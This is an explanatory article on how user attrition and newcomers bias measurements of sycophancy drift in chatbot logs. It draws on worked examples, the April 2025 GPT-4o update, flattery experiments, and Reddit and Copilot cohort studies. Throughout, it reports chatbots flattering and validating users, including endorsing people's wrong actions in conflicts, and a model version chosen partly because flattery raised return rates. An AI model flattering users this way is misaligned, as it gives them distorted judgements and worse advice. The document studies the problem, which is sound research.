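# Selection, attrition and survivorship bias in the chat logs of returning users

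## How the average can drift when no user's experience changes

A chatbot log records people's conversations with a product such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. It contains the messages on both sides, the dates and usually an identifier that links each person's conversations. Developers and academic researchers run automatic classifiers over these logs to see how a model behaves in ordinary use and whether its behaviour changes from month to month. One behaviour they look for is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

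Suppose the share of conversations containing flattery rises over half a year. The model may have become more flattering, but the share can also rise while the model treats each person exactly as before. The later months of the log include only people who were still using the chatbot, so the share rises if people who enjoy flattery stay and others leave. Treating those who stayed as representative of everyone who started is an error called survivorship bias.

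### Users, cohorts and departures

Measuring that error requires knowing which conversations belong to the same person. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used two logs that identify users in very different ways. Microsoft Copilot links conversations through account logins and cookies. WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered by offering free access to GPT models, has only a scrambled ("hashed") form of each user's internet address. Someone who moves between home and work can therefore count as two users, and an office full of people can count as one. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, but still urged caution about their results for individual WildChat users.

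A returning user is someone whose conversations appear in the log in more than one period. Users who signed up in the same period form a sign-up cohort, and a user's tenure is the time since they signed up. Even a good log may lack sign-up dates. The Copilot data, for example, did not mark first conversations, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everyone active between January and March 2024 and assumed that most people who first appeared from April onwards were new.

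Product attrition means that users stop using the chatbot, and study attrition means that participants stop answering the researchers, whether or not they still use it. Chat logs lose people only through product attrition, while a survey of chatbot users can lose people through both.

Returning users may be a small minority of those who ever appear. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, divided five years of a Reddit forum on Brexit into 27 periods and found that 70.5% of its users posted in only one of them. Fewer than 1% kept posting through three or more periods in a row. These figures do not carry over to chatbots, because a public forum differs from a chatbot and its silent readers leave no trace, but they show that a study of returning users can rest on a small fraction of all users.

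### Four causes of apparent drift

Apparent drift is a change over time in the logged rate of some behaviour, whatever its cause. It can come about in four ways.

The developer may have changed the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts. Studies reviewed in *Silent Updates* (2026) report that developers often make such changes without telling users. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to conspiratorial and delusional talk. They sent conversations to ChatGPT-5 through its programming interface on two occasions two months apart, using the same model name, and the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. Another language model played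 the user, starting from a set list of opening prompts, so a change in users cannot explain the reversal. The study had only 56 conversations in total, which is enough to detect a reversal but rather few for measuring its size.

Memory, a feature that stores facts about a user and feeds them into later conversations, may have changed how the model treats one user. The model stays the same while its input for this user grows. For example, a user who mentioned in March how proud she was of her novel may get warmer comments on it in June. Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests of the ordinary chat interface in ChatGPT's temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect later ones. That was sensible in an audit of the model, but it means their results leave out memory, which affects many returning users.

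A user's requests may change. Someone who switches from unit conversions to feedback on poems gives the model more opportunities to flatter. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared each conversation's opening message with the same user's earlier ones and found that both requests and phrasing became more similar over time. It also found that early interactions are strongly associated with whether a user stays in the long run, so what people ask for is linked from the start to who remains.

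The average may also have changed because different people are in the sample, which is called composition change. The other causes all produce within-user change, in which the same person's conversations change over time.

The four causes leave somewhat different patterns in the logs. A model update reaches every user on the same date, however long they have been using the model, whereas memory builds up with each person's use. A researcher who has only the overall rate can't see either pattern. One cause can also trigger another. For example, an update that makes a model more flattering may keep some users and drive away others, though whether flattery does bring people back is an empirical question.

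### A thousand users

A hypothetical example isolates the last cause. A thousand people sign up for a chatbot in the same month. For 300 of them, 40% of chats contain flattery, and each of these users returns each month with probability 0.9. For the other 700, 10% of chats contain flattery, and the probability of returning is 0.6. All active users have the same number of chats, nobody new joins, and the model never changes.

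| Months since sign-up | Users with flattery in 40% of chats | Users with flattery in 10% of chats | Logged rate of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 19% |
| 1 | 270 | 420 | 22% |
| 3 | 219 | 151 | 28% |
| 6 | 159 | 33 | 35% |
| 12 | 85 | 2 | 39% |

The logged rate nearly doubles in six months, even though no user's rate changes. It then keeps rising slowly towards 40%, the rate of the group that stays, but can never exceed it.

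Demographers have known about this mechanism for decades. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, used the example of convicts released from prison, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. This decline can occur even if no individual becomes less likely to reoffend. Suppose four-fifths of those released have a constant risk of 0.06 per unit of time, and the rest have a constant risk of 0.01. The overall risk starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 as the high-risk group returns to prison and drops out of the count. Vaupel and Yashin pointed out that the same can happen to any trait correlated with leaving, so the argument can also apply to flattery.

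For a single cohort, simple arithmetic separates the two kinds of change:

*later mean of stayers − first mean of everyone = (later mean of stayers − their own first mean) + (first mean of stayers − first mean of everyone)*

The equation holds for any data because the stayers' first mean is added once and subtracted once. The first bracket is within-user change among the stayers. The second is composition change, or how far the eventual stayers already differed from the whole cohort at the start. In the example, the stayers' mean was 35% both in their first month and at six months, so the 16-point rise consists of 0 points of within-user change and 16 points of composition change.

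Most published rates pool many cohorts, so they need a separate term for newcomers, which is the later mean of everybody present minus the later mean of the stayers. *Reproductive improvement and senescence in a long-lived bird* (Rebke, Coulson and colleagues, 2010) used all three terms to study how breeding success changes with age. On average, the birds in the colony raised 0.091 more fledglings at each age than at the age before. Rebke and colleagues attributed 0.065 of that increase to improvement in individual birds, 0.015 to the disappearance of poorer breeders and 0.010 to the arrival of better ones. Changes in which birds were present therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the increase.

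Newcomers can also offset the effect of departures. If another thousand people with the same initial mix join the chatbot every month, the pooled log has a flattery rate of 24% after six months, compared with 35% for the first cohort. The rate is lower because newcomers replenish the group that rarely gets flattery. Within-user change is still 0, departures from the first cohort add 16 points, and newcomers subtract between 10 and 11. A researcher who saw only the rise from 19% to 24% would not know how strong the selection was.

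The split depends on whether the average is taken over conversations or over people. If the 300 users with frequent flattery also chat twice as often as the rest, the starting rate is 24% averaged over conversations and 19% averaged over people, and a change in how much people chat will then move the conversation average by itself. Noise can also distort the split. Suppose people return because they happened to get more flattery than usual in their first few chats. The stayers' first mean is then too high, their later mean falls back to its normal level, and the first bracket is negative even though the model's treatment of them never changed. A longer baseline for each user reduces this error.

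Selection can also hide a real trend. Vaupel and Yashin imagine an animal species in which fat individuals die sooner than lean ones. Every animal could gain weight between the ages of three and four while the average weight of the living stays flat. So a steady flattery rate in a chatbot log is weak evidence that nothing has changed for individual users.

A change in the mix of users can even reverse the direction of a trend. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) collects examples from online platforms, including the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Among sittings of equal length, answers that users wrote later in the sitting were less likely to be accepted as the best answer. Across all the data, later answers were more likely to be accepted, because people who write many answers in one sitting tend to write better ones, and only those people write the answers that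 come late in a long sitting.

Lerman also proposes shuffling the data in time to see whether the trend remains. For the thousand chatbot users, one could randomly reassign each person's chats among the months in which that person was present. Shuffling would destroy any real sequence within a user, but the climb from 19% to 35% would remain almost unchanged. A trend that remains after shuffling must come from changes in which users were present.

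### Three kinds of missing data

So far the example has left out what the users who left would have experienced had they stayed. A
full table would have a row for each of the thousand users and a column for each month, and attrition leaves some of its cells empty. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that left them empty, and statisticians now sort missing data into three kinds on that basis.

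Data are missing completely at random when the chance of being missing has nothing to do with the data. If a storage fault wipes every tenth chatbot account, the log shrinks but the remaining users are still a fair sample. (The phrase is younger than the idea. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, note that Rubin's paper does not contain it and speaks of data "observed at random" instead.)

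Data are "missing at random", a rather misleading name, when the chance of being missing may depend on what the researcher has observed but, given that, not on the missing values themselves. Suppose users with little flattery in their logged chats leave more often, but among users with the same logged history, leaving is unrelated to what their later chats would have contained. The users who stay are then a skewed sample, but the researcher can use the log to correct for this, for instance by giving users more weight if others like them tended to leave. The thousand users fit this description if the log records each user's group, perhaps because the groups have different subscription plans. They fit it only roughly if the researcher has to guess the group from a handful of chats, since two users with identical short histories may then have quite different odds of leaving and quite different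 later chats.

Data are missing not at random when the chance of being missing depends on the missing values, even after accounting for everything observed. *Informative Drop‐Out in Longitudinal Data Analysis* (Diggle and Kenward, 1994) treats the case where people leave a study for such reasons. For example, a chatbot user might receive lavish praise for a business plan in a conversation he later deletes, lose money and never come back. The log then contains unremarkable chats and no later activity. Another user might find the chatbot's growing warmth cloying and quit without complaining, so the log never records the next chats, which would have shown more of that warmth.

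This third kind is hard to identify because the evidence needed is missing. Diggle and Kenward modelled the measurements together with the probability of dropping out, which could depend on measurements that nobody recorded. They could then test whether the unrecorded values mattered, but the test depends on the rest of the model being correct. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that the observed data alone can never show whether dropout depends on unrecorded values. They took any fitted model in which it does and rewrote it separately for each pattern of observed and missing values. One component of the rewritten model, the distribution of the missing values given the observed ones, doesn't affect how well the model fits, since there are no data to compare it with. Replacing that component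 with the one implied by missingness at random gives a new model that fits the observed data exactly as well as the old.

The flattery rate for the full thousand users depends on what would have happened to the 808 or so who had left by the sixth month. If they would have carried on as before, the rate would still be 19%. But if the 667 leavers from the low-flattery group quit because the model was about to start flattering them in half of their chats, the rate would have been 46%. The log is the same in both cases, so a researcher needs outside evidence to choose between them, such as interviews with people who left. Without it, the researcher can only report how the answer changes under different assumptions about the leavers.

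## GPT-4o in 2025: does flattery bring users back?

The logged rate of flattery climbed among the thousand users because the heavily flattered ones were more likely to return. That was an assumption. How much depends on it is easy to work out, since for any one period in which nobody's own rate changes, the expected effect of departures is

*flattery rate among those who return − flattery rate among everyone = covariance of flattery rate and return probability ÷ average return probability*

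The covariance is positive when users whose chats contain more flattery are more likely to return. In the example, it is 0.0189 and the average return probability is 0.69, so the logged rate of flattery rises by 2.7 points in the first month, from 19% to about 22%. The rate would stay the same if the covariance were zero, however many users left, and would fall if it were negative.

Attrition raises the share of logged chats that contain flattery only if users who are flattered more often are also more likely to stay. If a model flattered every user equally often, that share would stay the same even if everyone who disliked flattery left. In practice, some users are flattered more than others because they ask for different things and give the model different instructions. But a positive correlation between flattery and retention doesn't prove that flattery brings users back. People who want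 feedback on their poems, for example, may get a lot of praise and stay for some other reason. The logged share rises in either case, but a developer who wants to predict how a less flattering model would affect its user numbers needs to know whether flattery causes people to return.

### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside OpenAI by that April. Their account draws on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates for the next update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them by giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing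 the results. The standout was a version labelled HH internally. Users preferred its responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) dates the rollout to 24 and 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to soften the behaviour. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about a day.

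That document was the company's second explanation. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. In the second, it wrote that its A/B tests covered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave that more weight than its expert testers' doubts. Neither statement gives a return rate, the number of people in the test or its length. "Usage patterns" may well include how often people returned, but the specific claim that they came back more often comes from the four employees.

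Even if they are right, the higher return rate can't be attributed to flattery alone, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and given it newer data, and either might bring people back. The comparison probably also started from a flattering model. OpenAI went back to a March update, labelled GG internally, which was among the versions that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. If the test compared HH with GG, it measured the effect of adding more flattery to a model that was already very flattering.

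Other reports from inside the company are consistent with this. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that engagement rose significantly after OpenAI began to rely more on users' one-click ratings in training. A person who worked on the model called the rise in daily active users a "'wow' bump". This evidence is valuable because it concerns what people did, but daily active users are a poor measure of retention. The count includes newcomers, and it rises if weekly visitors start to visit daily, even if nobody keeps using the product for longer.

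The response to a less validating model also hints that flattery brings users back. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, which it replaced as the default in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the new version wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. He also described the competitive pressure as the greatest the company had ever seen, so some of those users may have found a rival they preferred.

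### What people say after one flattering conversation

An experiment can vary flattery while keeping the rest of the product the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two such experiments, with 1,604 participants, in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The journal version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

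In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined being in one of four personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writers. Half of the participants read a reply that affirmed the writer's actions, and the other half read one that agreed with the forum. The researchers also made the tone either warm or machine-like. The added experiment, with 801 people, used the machine-like replies again but told some participants that a person had written them.

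The last experiment came closest to ordinary use. Its 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. They recruited 1,713 people, screened out 881 who had no sufficiently similar conflict to discuss, and dropped 32 who failed an attention check. They verified that the flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

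The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming replies, compared with the disapproving ones, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI source (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
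| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattery raised stated willingness to return by 13% in both the first experiment and the live chat. After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming version also rated themselves about 25% more in the right in the conflict and were about 10% less willing to make amends. All of these effects are statistically significant.

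The result on returning is consistent across three designs, and random assignment means that flattery caused it. But Cheng and colleagues measured only intention. Straight after a single exchange, they asked participants how likely they would be to use the model for similar questions in the future, and nobody checked whether anyone came back. A paid participant can easily choose 6 instead of 5, but a real user has to remember the chatbot next week and prefer it to a friend or a rival product. The question was also about advice on conflicts. Someone could resolve never to discuss his marriage with a chatbot again but still use it every day for spreadsheets, and he would appear in the logs as a returning user.

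The comparison may also exaggerate how much flattery attracts people, because the alternative was a chatbot that took the other side. Some of the gap could come from people avoiding criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, explaining that participants often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In one of its experiments, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who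 preferred the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. This is still a stated choice rather than a return visit, but it gives a better idea of how tastes divide, since nearly half chose the neutral or challenging chatbot.

### Users who object

The public reaction to HH was hostile. Users flooded social media with frustrated posts and examples of the chatbot's gushing tone, as Goldman (2025) described in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about flattery in about 9.5% of the discussions it analysed. Some users in these discussions no longer knew which of ChatGPT's judgements to believe, and some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on praise. Others valued the model's support and used it as an accessible form of therapy.

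None of this shows that the critics left. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, cites the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when an unhappy customer leaves, and voice, when the customer stays and complains. People who post screenshots of bad replies are using voice, and many of them presumably opened ChatGPT again the next day. The users who left over the flattery may have said nothing. HH was also the default for only about four days, which is too short to learn who would have stayed with it for months.

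The complaints suggest that flattery doesn't attract everyone, and the covariance between flattery and returning may be positive for some kinds of users and negative for others. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 programmers, half get flattery in 40% of their chats and half in 10%. If flattery annoys them, so that the first half return with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.8, the logged rate of flattery falls from 25% to about 23% after one period. Another 1,000 people, who use the chatbot for company, get flattery at the same two rates but with the return probabilities swapped, so their logged rate rises from 25% to about 27%. The pooled rate stays at exactly 25%, and an analyst who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that departures had nothing to do with flattery.

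The experiments do little to identify such groups. Cheng and colleagues tested whether traits such as gender, personality and previous use of AI changed the effect of flattery on people's stated intention to return, and found no significant differences. This is some evidence against the idea that flattery repels an easily recognised type of person. But an average gain of 0.6 points could come from a small gain for everyone, or from a large gain for most people and a loss for the rest. The second case would have more effect on who remains in a log.

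Users can also change ChatGPT's style instead of leaving. ChatGPT accepts standing instructions, and OpenAI (2026) has since added base styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth. Someone who dislikes praise can turn it down and stay, which weakens any link between disliking flattery and leaving. People who enjoy warmth can turn it up, and if they also stay longer, the covariance between warmth and staying grows.

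### After the first week, the two groups differ

The A/B win and the angry reaction are compatible, because a version can win on average while most users like it less. In a hypothetical test with two groups of 1,000 people, each group has 300 people who like flattery and 700 who mildly dislike it. With the old version, each person has a 0.70 probability of returning each week. With the new, more flattering version, the probability is 0.90 for those who like flattery and 0.65 for the others.

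| Weeks since start | Old version: still active | Share who like flattery | New version: still active | Share who like flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 700 | 30% | 725 | 37% |
| 2 | 490 | 30% | 539 | 45% |
| 4 | 240 | 30% | 322 | 61% |

The new version has a higher return rate in the first week, 72.5% against 70% for the old one, even though it makes seven in ten users less likely to return. This result is valid because users were assigned to versions at random and the return rate counts everyone who started, including those who left.

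The same departures bias any comparison among the people who are still active. Suppose that people who like flattery discuss personal matters in 50% of their chats and the others in 20%, whichever version they have. At the start, 29% of chats in both groups are personal. By the fourth week, the share is still 29% with the old version but 38% with the new one. No user's behavior has changed, but an analyst might report that the new version gets people to open up. Average satisfaction would also rise, since the people most likely to give a thumbs-down have gone. Random assignment made the groups alike only on the first day, because the version then affected who stayed.

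Equal return rates would not rule this out. If the new version's return probabilities were 0.84 for people who like flattery and 0.64 for the rest, both groups would keep 700 people after a week, but 36% of those with the new version would like flattery, against 30% of those with the old. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting everyone assigned to each version, as the return rate does. But some outcomes, such as the content of chats, exist only for people who keep chatting, so counting everyone requires some assumption about those who stopped.

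### The last users of GPT-4o

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason it gave was that "only 0.1% of users" still chose the model each day.

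Most users could not choose GPT-4o, so the 0.1% figure is weak evidence of how many people wanted a flattering model once a better one was available. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, GPT-4o was open only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of users paid that much (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also counts daily use, so on any given day it misses most people who opened GPT-4o only once or twice a week. OpenAI did not say whether it meant 0.1% of daily or of weekly users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if it meant weekly users, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people.

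Most people who stopped using GPT-4o were still using ChatGPT, where OpenAI had moved them to another model. They would still appear as returning users in a log of all ChatGPT conversations, but a log of only GPT-4o conversations would show a large wave of departures. Most of those departures would be due to the changed default rather than to users' opinions of flattery.

Many of the people who stayed with GPT-4o loved its manner, while others had built routines around it or objected to losing the choice. Some had told OpenAI that they preferred its warmth, and some that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Lai analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of them and of dependence on the model for work in about 13%, with roughly 6% showing both. Only 381 accounts wrote those posts, so a few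 prolific people could shift the percentages. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection and classed 15% of the posts it could code as accounts of experiences with GPT-4o, 11% as collective action and 10% as arguments about users' rights and the governance of AI.

An analyst with linked histories could still measure change within each remaining user by comparing their GPT-4o chats from January 2026 with their chats from the previous spring. This would provide almost no information about the spring average across all users. If the remaining users were one in a thousand of the original users, and every one of their spring chats had contained flattery, they would have added a tenth of a percentage point to the original flattery rate. Researchers could also test the model directly, as Kirgis and colleagues did with ChatGPT-5, because GPT-4o remained available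 to developers through OpenAI's API after it left ChatGPT. Such a test would lack the system prompt and stored memories that shaped GPT-4o's replies in ChatGPT.

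## Reddit and Microsoft Copilot: new arrivals moved the average

Researchers who study online forums encountered the problem of changing membership long before chatbot logs existed. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015) asked whether Reddit was getting worse, as some users believed. They had 1.17 billion comments and 114 million submissions (posts that start a discussion), nearly all of the site's public activity from October 2007 to December 2014. Each post carried a date and a username, so they could group users into cohorts by the calendar year of their first post and follow each cohort separately.

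### Shorter comments overall, longer comments in every cohort

Barbosa and colleagues used comment length as one measure of effort. The table gives the mean length, almost certainly in characters, for the whole site and three of the cohorts.

| Year | Everyone | Joined in 2008 | Joined in 2010 | Joined in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 204 | 198 | – | – |
| 2010 | 193 | 204 | 184 | – |
| 2012 | 178 | 221 | 197 | 167 |
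| 2014 | 176 | 229 | 204 | 172 |

Reddit's average comment length fell even though the people who stayed were writing longer comments. It fell because the site was growing exponentially and newer cohorts wrote shorter comments. People who joined in 2008 averaged 198 in their first year, and people who joined in 2013 averaged 164. A manager who saw only the overall average might wrongly conclude that users were losing interest, and look for ways to get them to write more.

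This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the newcomers' effect. Everyone who commented in 2008 had joined by the end of that year, and their average was 204. In 2014, those still commenting averaged somewhere between 229 (the 2008 cohort) and 246 (the people already there in 2007). The average of these early users had therefore risen by 25 to 42, while later arrivals pulled the site's average down by 53 to 70.

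Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, worked out when such a reversal can happen. Like the earlier equation for individual users, theirs separates change within groups from composition change. Composition change is zero unless the groups' shares change and the groups differ in the behaviour being measured. Both conditions held on Reddit. An analyst studying flattery in a chatbot log could use sign-up cohorts as the groups and check both conditions before trying a more complicated analysis.

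Split data can mislead even when they reverse the overall trend. Alipourfard and colleagues searched 110 pairs of variables from Stack Exchange and found seven reversals. In one, people who had written more answers were more likely to have their next answer accepted, but among people with the same reputation score, those who had written more were less likely to. Users earn reputation partly by having answers accepted. Someone who needed 500 answers to reach a score that another person reached with 50 is probably the weaker answerer, so the comparison within a score doesn't show that practice makes anyone worse. Splitting users by the year they joined avoids this problem, because nothing they do later can change that year.

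### Splitting cohorts by how long people stayed

Even within a cohort, a rising average doesn't prove that anyone changed. The 2008 cohort's figure for 2014 covers only the members who were still there, and they may always have written longer comments. Barbosa and colleagues therefore split each cohort again by lifespan, the time between a person's first and last posts. Nobody with a lifespan of three to four years leaves during the first three years, so permanent departures can't explain a change in that group's average over those years. (Temporary absences still can, because each month's average includes only people who posted that month.)

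In the pooled data, people who had been on Reddit longer posted more per month. Within each lifespan group, however, the posting rate was flat or fell slightly over time. People who left early had posted less from the beginning, so the pooled average rose as they left. The same mechanism raised the rate of flattery among the thousand chatbot users.

Comment length, by contrast, rose within every lifespan group, so the people who stayed did come to write longer comments. The people who left sooner had written longer comments than the rest of their cohort, which surprised the researchers, who had expected less effort from people about to leave. Their departures therefore lowered each cohort's average and hid part of the increase among individuals.

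Barbosa and colleagues also counted how many comments people wrote for each submission. The results for the three behaviours were:

| Behaviour | Trend within lifespan groups | Who left sooner | Effect of departures on the cohort's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per month | Flat or slightly falling | People who posted little | Raised it |
| Length of comments | Rising | People who wrote long comments | Lowered it |
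| Comments per submission | Rising | People who commented relatively little | Raised it |

The same departures raised two averages and lowered the third. An analyst who finds that departures hardly affect message length in a chatbot log therefore still has to repeat the split to learn how they affect flattery, and likewise for each other behaviour.

Grouping users by lifespan is also difficult, because a lifespan is known only once it is over. Someone whose last recorded post is from December 2014 may have kept posting for years, and someone who seems to have left may be taking a long break. Barbosa and colleagues warned that their results describe the people active at any given time and shouldn't be applied to all users. Splitting users into finer groups can't show how people who left early would have commented later.

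### A year in which every cohort changed

Reddit also provides a case where newcomers and established users moved in the same direction. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, analysed 5.1 billion comments made up to the end of 2018. They placed each community on a left–right scale by which other communities its members used, and measured polarisation as the average distance of political comments from the centre, in standard deviations. Monthly polarisation stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 from 2012 to the end of 2015. It rose sharply in 2016 and peaked at 1.86 in November, the month of the US presidential election.

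Waller and Anderson grouped people by the year of their first political comment. The polarisation of established cohorts usually held steady or fell, but in 2016 it rose in every active cohort. The newcomers of 2016 added to the rise. They wrote 38% of that year's political comments, and if they had arrived at the average level of 2015, the year's increase would have been 54% smaller.

A chatbot update should produce a similar pattern, but so could an outside event, such as an election that changed what everyone asked about. On Reddit, the cause was probably an event outside the platform. The timing narrows the possible causes, but a researcher would still have to test the model directly to find out whether it had changed.

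The Reddit figures also depend on what counts as a newcomer. Someone who had discussed video games on Reddit since 2010 and first commented on politics in 2016 counts as new. This is composition change in a log of political comments, but it would be within-user change in a log of all comments. Similarly, if researchers studied flattery only in conversations about relationships, a programmer who had used the chatbot for two years would look like a new user when she first asked about her marriage.

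### Copilot users in 2024

Hicke and Tomlinson made this kind of comparison for a chatbot, using Microsoft Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. Their population sample contained about 1,000 conversations from each day, 175,061 in all. Their user sample contained every conversation that 11,905 people had during those six months. To get enough heavy users, they drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and a similar number who were active on 50 days or more. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each conversation by purpose, subject and whether the chatbot had completed the user's task.

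Over six months, the number of messages users sent per conversation and the length of their sentences both grew about 1.5-fold in the population sample. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. One possible explanation is that people were learning to give the chatbot harder work.

Individual users changed much less. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last using paired t-tests, which test whether the average change per person is larger than chance would produce. The complexity of users' messages rose by 6 to 10%, and task completion by 0 to 2%. Moderately active people sent fewer messages per conversation over time, even though the population average rose. Changes within users were about a third the size of the population trends and about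 a tenth the size of the differences between light and heavy users.

Hicke and Tomlinson attributed the population trends to new users with different habits. At their reviewers' suggestion, they grouped people who were active on only one to four days by when they first appeared. Later arrivals differed from earlier ones in much the same way as the overall population had changed over time. These people used Copilot so little that they had hardly any time to learn.

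*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* also found a link between early interactions and staying. WildChat users who phrased their early requests in more varied ways kept using the chatbot for longer. However, the study excluded anyone with three or fewer sessions, and WildChat's users are unusual in other ways.

### Weak points in the Copilot comparison

Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people by their total number of active days, which depends partly on whether they stayed. Someone who left on the tenth day could not reach the 26 active days required for the heavy group, so the changes reported for heavy users are changes among people who kept using Copilot. The comparison of quarters also requires at least four active days, one for each quarter, so it excludes people who tried Copilot once or twice and gave up. This removes only about 6% of the user sample, but the sample contains similar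 numbers of people at each level of activity, and very light users are much more common among Copilot users in general.

Because the data end in September, people who arrive late have less time to accumulate active days. Someone who uses Copilot every other day and arrives on 24 September can be active on at most four days, and so counts as a light user. The same person arriving on 1 April would be active on about 90 days and count as a heavy user. In the one-to-four-day group, the late arrivals therefore include more people with a heavy user's habits than the early arrivals do. Heavy users write longer messages from early on, so the late arrivals would look more sophisticated even if the people joining Copilot had not changed. Counting everyone's active days over the same period, such as the first 30 days after they appear, would remove this bias.

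Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone active from January to March, so the population sample for April consisted almost entirely of people they took to be new. The September sample also included people who had stayed for up to five months and were probably heavier users than average. As in the earlier example with newcomers joining every month, some of the trend may come from light users leaving and heavy users accumulating. That would still be a change in the mix of users, so it doesn't undermine the finding that individuals changed little, but it makes the role of new arrivals less certain.

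Misidentifying people could make individuals look more stable than they were. A person who deletes her cookies in July, for instance, may appear as one user who left and another who arrived. If her requests had become more complex by then, the analysis would count her progress as a difference between two people.

The comparison between users and the population also uses two measures of time. A quarter means a quarter of a user's active days for individuals, but a quarter of the six months for the population. Someone whose four active days all fell in the same week had only that week in which to change, while the population had six months. The three-to-one ratio is therefore only a rough guide. The comparison is fairer for heavy users, whose histories cover at least 26 days, although Hicke and Tomlinson cut these histories off after the fiftieth active day.

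The labels for task completion were unreliable. Two people who labelled 300 WildChat conversations agreed on only 62% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.25. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. These conversations included many more supposed failures than ordinary use does. After correcting for that, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated agreement of 72% and 81%. Many of the disputed conversations contained no real task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treated completion as a sign of how concrete the request was.

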